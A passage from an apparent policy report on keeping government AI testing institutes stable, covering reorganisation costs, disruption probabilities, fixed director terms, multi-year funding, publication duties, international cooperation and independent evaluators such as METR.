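| Innovation, Universities and Skills | 2007 | £15.3 million | 22% |
| Energy and Climate Change | 2008 | £15.7 million | 20% |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2001 | £31.0 million | 18% |
| Work and Pensions | 2001 | £173.4 million | 3% |

A new policy department cost at least £15 million in its first year, mainly for buildings and extra staff to support its ministers. The Department for Work and Pensions cost far more because it merged two workforces on different pay scales. Raising salaries to match accounted for £140 million of the total, according to *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019).

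The Institute for Government later estimated the value of the work lost while staff adjust, assuming that 20% of them lose 20% of their productivity for ten months. For the business and energy department created in 2016, this came to £34 million, which the institute's *Creating and dismantling government departments* counts on top of the direct costs. Ten months may be too short, since Dunton noted in Civil Service World that these changes can take much longer to complete.

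The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganisations between May 2005 and June 2009, and estimated that the 51 in its survey cost £780 million, or about £15 million each. Arm's-length bodies accounted for about 85% of that cost. The auditors could not say whether the changes had been worth it, because no department had set measures for tracking the benefits.

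Most of the £15 million cost does not apply to a small technical unit. A renamed institute needs a new logo and website, but no ministerial offices or payroll system. The auditors also left 42 reorganisations, mainly smaller ones, out of their costing, so the auditors' average probably overstates the cost of a typical small change.

The productivity rule is easier to apply. Twenty per cent of 20% is 4%, which over ten months comes to 3.3% of a year's work. That equals 3.3 years of one person's time in an institute of 100 people, and less than five months in an office of 12. Those losses are small, but the rule spreads them evenly across the workforce. If an office of 12 loses the only person who knows how to run the biological tests, the loss could be much larger than the formula implies. The Institute for Government's figures also leave out lost institutional memory and damaged relationships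 with outsiders, and a testing institute relies heavily on both.

The time a reorganisation takes may matter more than the money it costs. The 2010 study found that a new department takes at least two years to settle and three or more to deliver the expected benefits. *Subjecting Donald Trump's War against the Administrative State to Management Science* puts the average government reorganisation at over 14 months, compared with 11 in private companies, and reports that longer ones are much less successful. The UK institute's last three changes came about 15 and then 17 months apart. Full reorganisations that often would have left it hardly ever settled, but the 2025 change moved nobody to another department, so the disruption was much smaller.

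Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the science ministry, the institute's parent, had just recovered from its creation in 2023 when Burnham broke it up. In 2010 the auditors proposed a two-year "cool-off" period for such cases. Most staff would stay where they were and only reporting lines would change, until a review decided whether a permanent move was worthwhile. That would suit a testing institute, because its researchers could keep their equipment, colleagues and company contacts while ministers tried out a new arrangement.

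### The chance of ten unbroken years

Suppose a testing programme has serious disruptions at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. Under the survival formula used earlier for agencies, its chance of running for ten years without a serious disruption is exp(−0.2 × 10) = 0.135, or about 14%. The table shows this chance at different rates.

| Serious disruptions per year | Five years unbroken | Ten years unbroken | Twenty years unbroken |
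|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 2% | less than 0.1% |

A serious disruption is one that stops the tests, or their publication, for months, so a new name alone does not count. The calculation assumes that the rate of disruption is the same every year and that one disruption does not affect the chance of another. Neither assumption is quite right. The risk probably rises after a change of government, and if AI bodies follow the pattern that Carpenter and Lewis found, it should fall after roughly their first decade.

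The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the record is too short to provide a better one. The UK institute and the US centre have existed for a combined 6.2 years and have had one such disruption, the American halt to publication. That is 0.16 a year, which gives a 20% chance of ten unbroken years. But a single event is compatible with any rate from about 0.004 to 0.9 a year, so the chance could be from almost zero to 96%.

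The length of a disruption matters as well as how often one happens. If a programme runs for five years on average and then needs two to recover, roughly as the Economic Research Service did, it is fully working 71% of the time. If it recovers in six months, that rises to 91%. An institute can shorten its recovery without a new law by writing down its methods, keeping its old test environments and training more than one person to run each test.

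### When a change is worth its cost

A fixed remit can be worse than a changing one. In 2018 British ministers asked their new ethics centre to begin with online targeting and bias in algorithms. If a statute had limited it to those subjects, it could not have studied chatbots when they became popular four years later. The UK institute's founding paper did not mention fraud or AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but both are now part of its work. Its directors' 2026 letter dealt with AI systems that help build their successors, a danger that was much more remote in 2023.

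These examples support adding new risks to a remit more strongly than removing old ones. In 2025 ministers could have given the institute work on crime without telling it not to focus on bias. Their one good reason to cut something was that a body of 100 people cannot study everything.

Security may also be easier to defend in budget negotiations than safety. An institute that helps the police and the intelligence agencies gains powerful allies who would object if a minister tried to close it. The British institute has received more money since its rename and has survived the abolition of its ministry. The security label does not guarantee good funding, as the American centre's small budget shows, and it can bring more secrecy.

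Some reorganisations of whole departments have worked. Senior officials interviewed for the 2010 study spoke well of the Department for Work and Pensions despite its cost. Before that merger, a committee compared two ways of combining the services and ran local trials. One official said that a major restructuring made it easier to bring in new people with a fresh view. The Institute for Government's *Ministers should not forget the human side of rearranging departments* accepts that disruption is not reason enough by itself to avoid change. But the institute's earlier study found that changes made for purely political reasons were the least likely to bring real benefits, and most of the new names for AI bodies seem to have been political.

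### Fixed terms and protected money

A director with a fixed term of five or six years would stay through at least one election, and ministers would have to explain an early removal. The House bill to write the US centre into law does not set such a term.

A fixed term alone does little to protect a director from dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term by law, but in August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer hours after the bureau published poor employment figures. Limits on who can dismiss a director matter more. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove them, but that office belongs to Congress. Presidents resist such limits on officials in their own departments, and a long term also makes a bad director harder to replace.

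Multi-year funding would let an institute offer longer contracts and plan tests that take years. It would also stop opponents from closing a body by leaving it out of one annual budget, which is how Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. However, a legislature can take back money it has already promised. For decades Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion of that money, and the corporation began to shut down within weeks.

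### A duty to publish

The agricultural agencies provide the best evidence for any of these remedies. Government Executive (2023) reported that the Economic Research Service's journal articles and research reports fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020, after the move. The agency's regular outlook reports on farm markets held steady. Officials told GAO that they put these reports first because a statute required them.

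A similar law could require a testing institute to publish, within a few months of each model's release, which risks it tested for and what it found. The institute could give dangerous details to a legislative committee in private. If such a law had covered the US centre, officials would have broken it by pausing the centre's reports on American models.

The agricultural case also shows the weakness of the idea, since the required reports probably survived partly because other research was cut instead. A law can set how often an institute publishes, but it is harder to make its reports frank. Managers could meet a deadline with two bland pages, or use a national security exemption to withhold the important part. Companies might also offer less access if they knew every bad result would become public.

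### Sharing the work among countries

If several countries run the same tests, one government's decision cannot end the whole series. Under the rate used above, a single programme has a 14% chance of running for ten years without a break. The chance that at least one programme does so is 25% with two independent programmes and 52% with five. Sharing helps even more with shorter interruptions. If two such programmes are each working 71% of the time, at least one is working 92% of the time.

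Those figures are calculated as if the programmes fail independently, which is too optimistic. Governments copy one another, and all the foreign institutes depend on a few American companies. The US government can order those companies to cut off foreign access, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The world already benefits from having more than one tester, though, because the UK institute has kept publishing findings on American models since the US centre stopped.

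Most of the other institutes are too small to replace either of them. They could specialise, for example in testing models in their own languages, and agree on a few common tests that every member repeats each year. The international network could coordinate this, but its guidance is voluntary.

### Independent evaluators and the International AI Safety Report

Ministers cannot rename or close a private evaluator. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and has used the same method on several generations of models. It can therefore maintain a series of results through a change of government.

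Private evaluators need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and sometimes accept conditions to get it. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Private evaluators also usually lack access to classified information, which limits what they can learn about biological and nuclear risks. Compulsory independent audits, such as those proposed in the FRONTIER Act, would make them less dependent on developers' permission. But if companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient. The self-regulatory organisation that Jay Clayton may permit would have a similar problem.

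The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. With so many backers, no single government can easily rewrite its conclusions. Its successive editions are also a public record of how expert opinion has changed.

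It has no permanent legal basis, however, and the UK institute provides its secretariat, so a British decision could disrupt it. If that happened, the UN's scientific panel could take over some of its role. Both groups review evidence that others have produced rather than testing models themselves, so they will have less to review if the testing institutes publish less.
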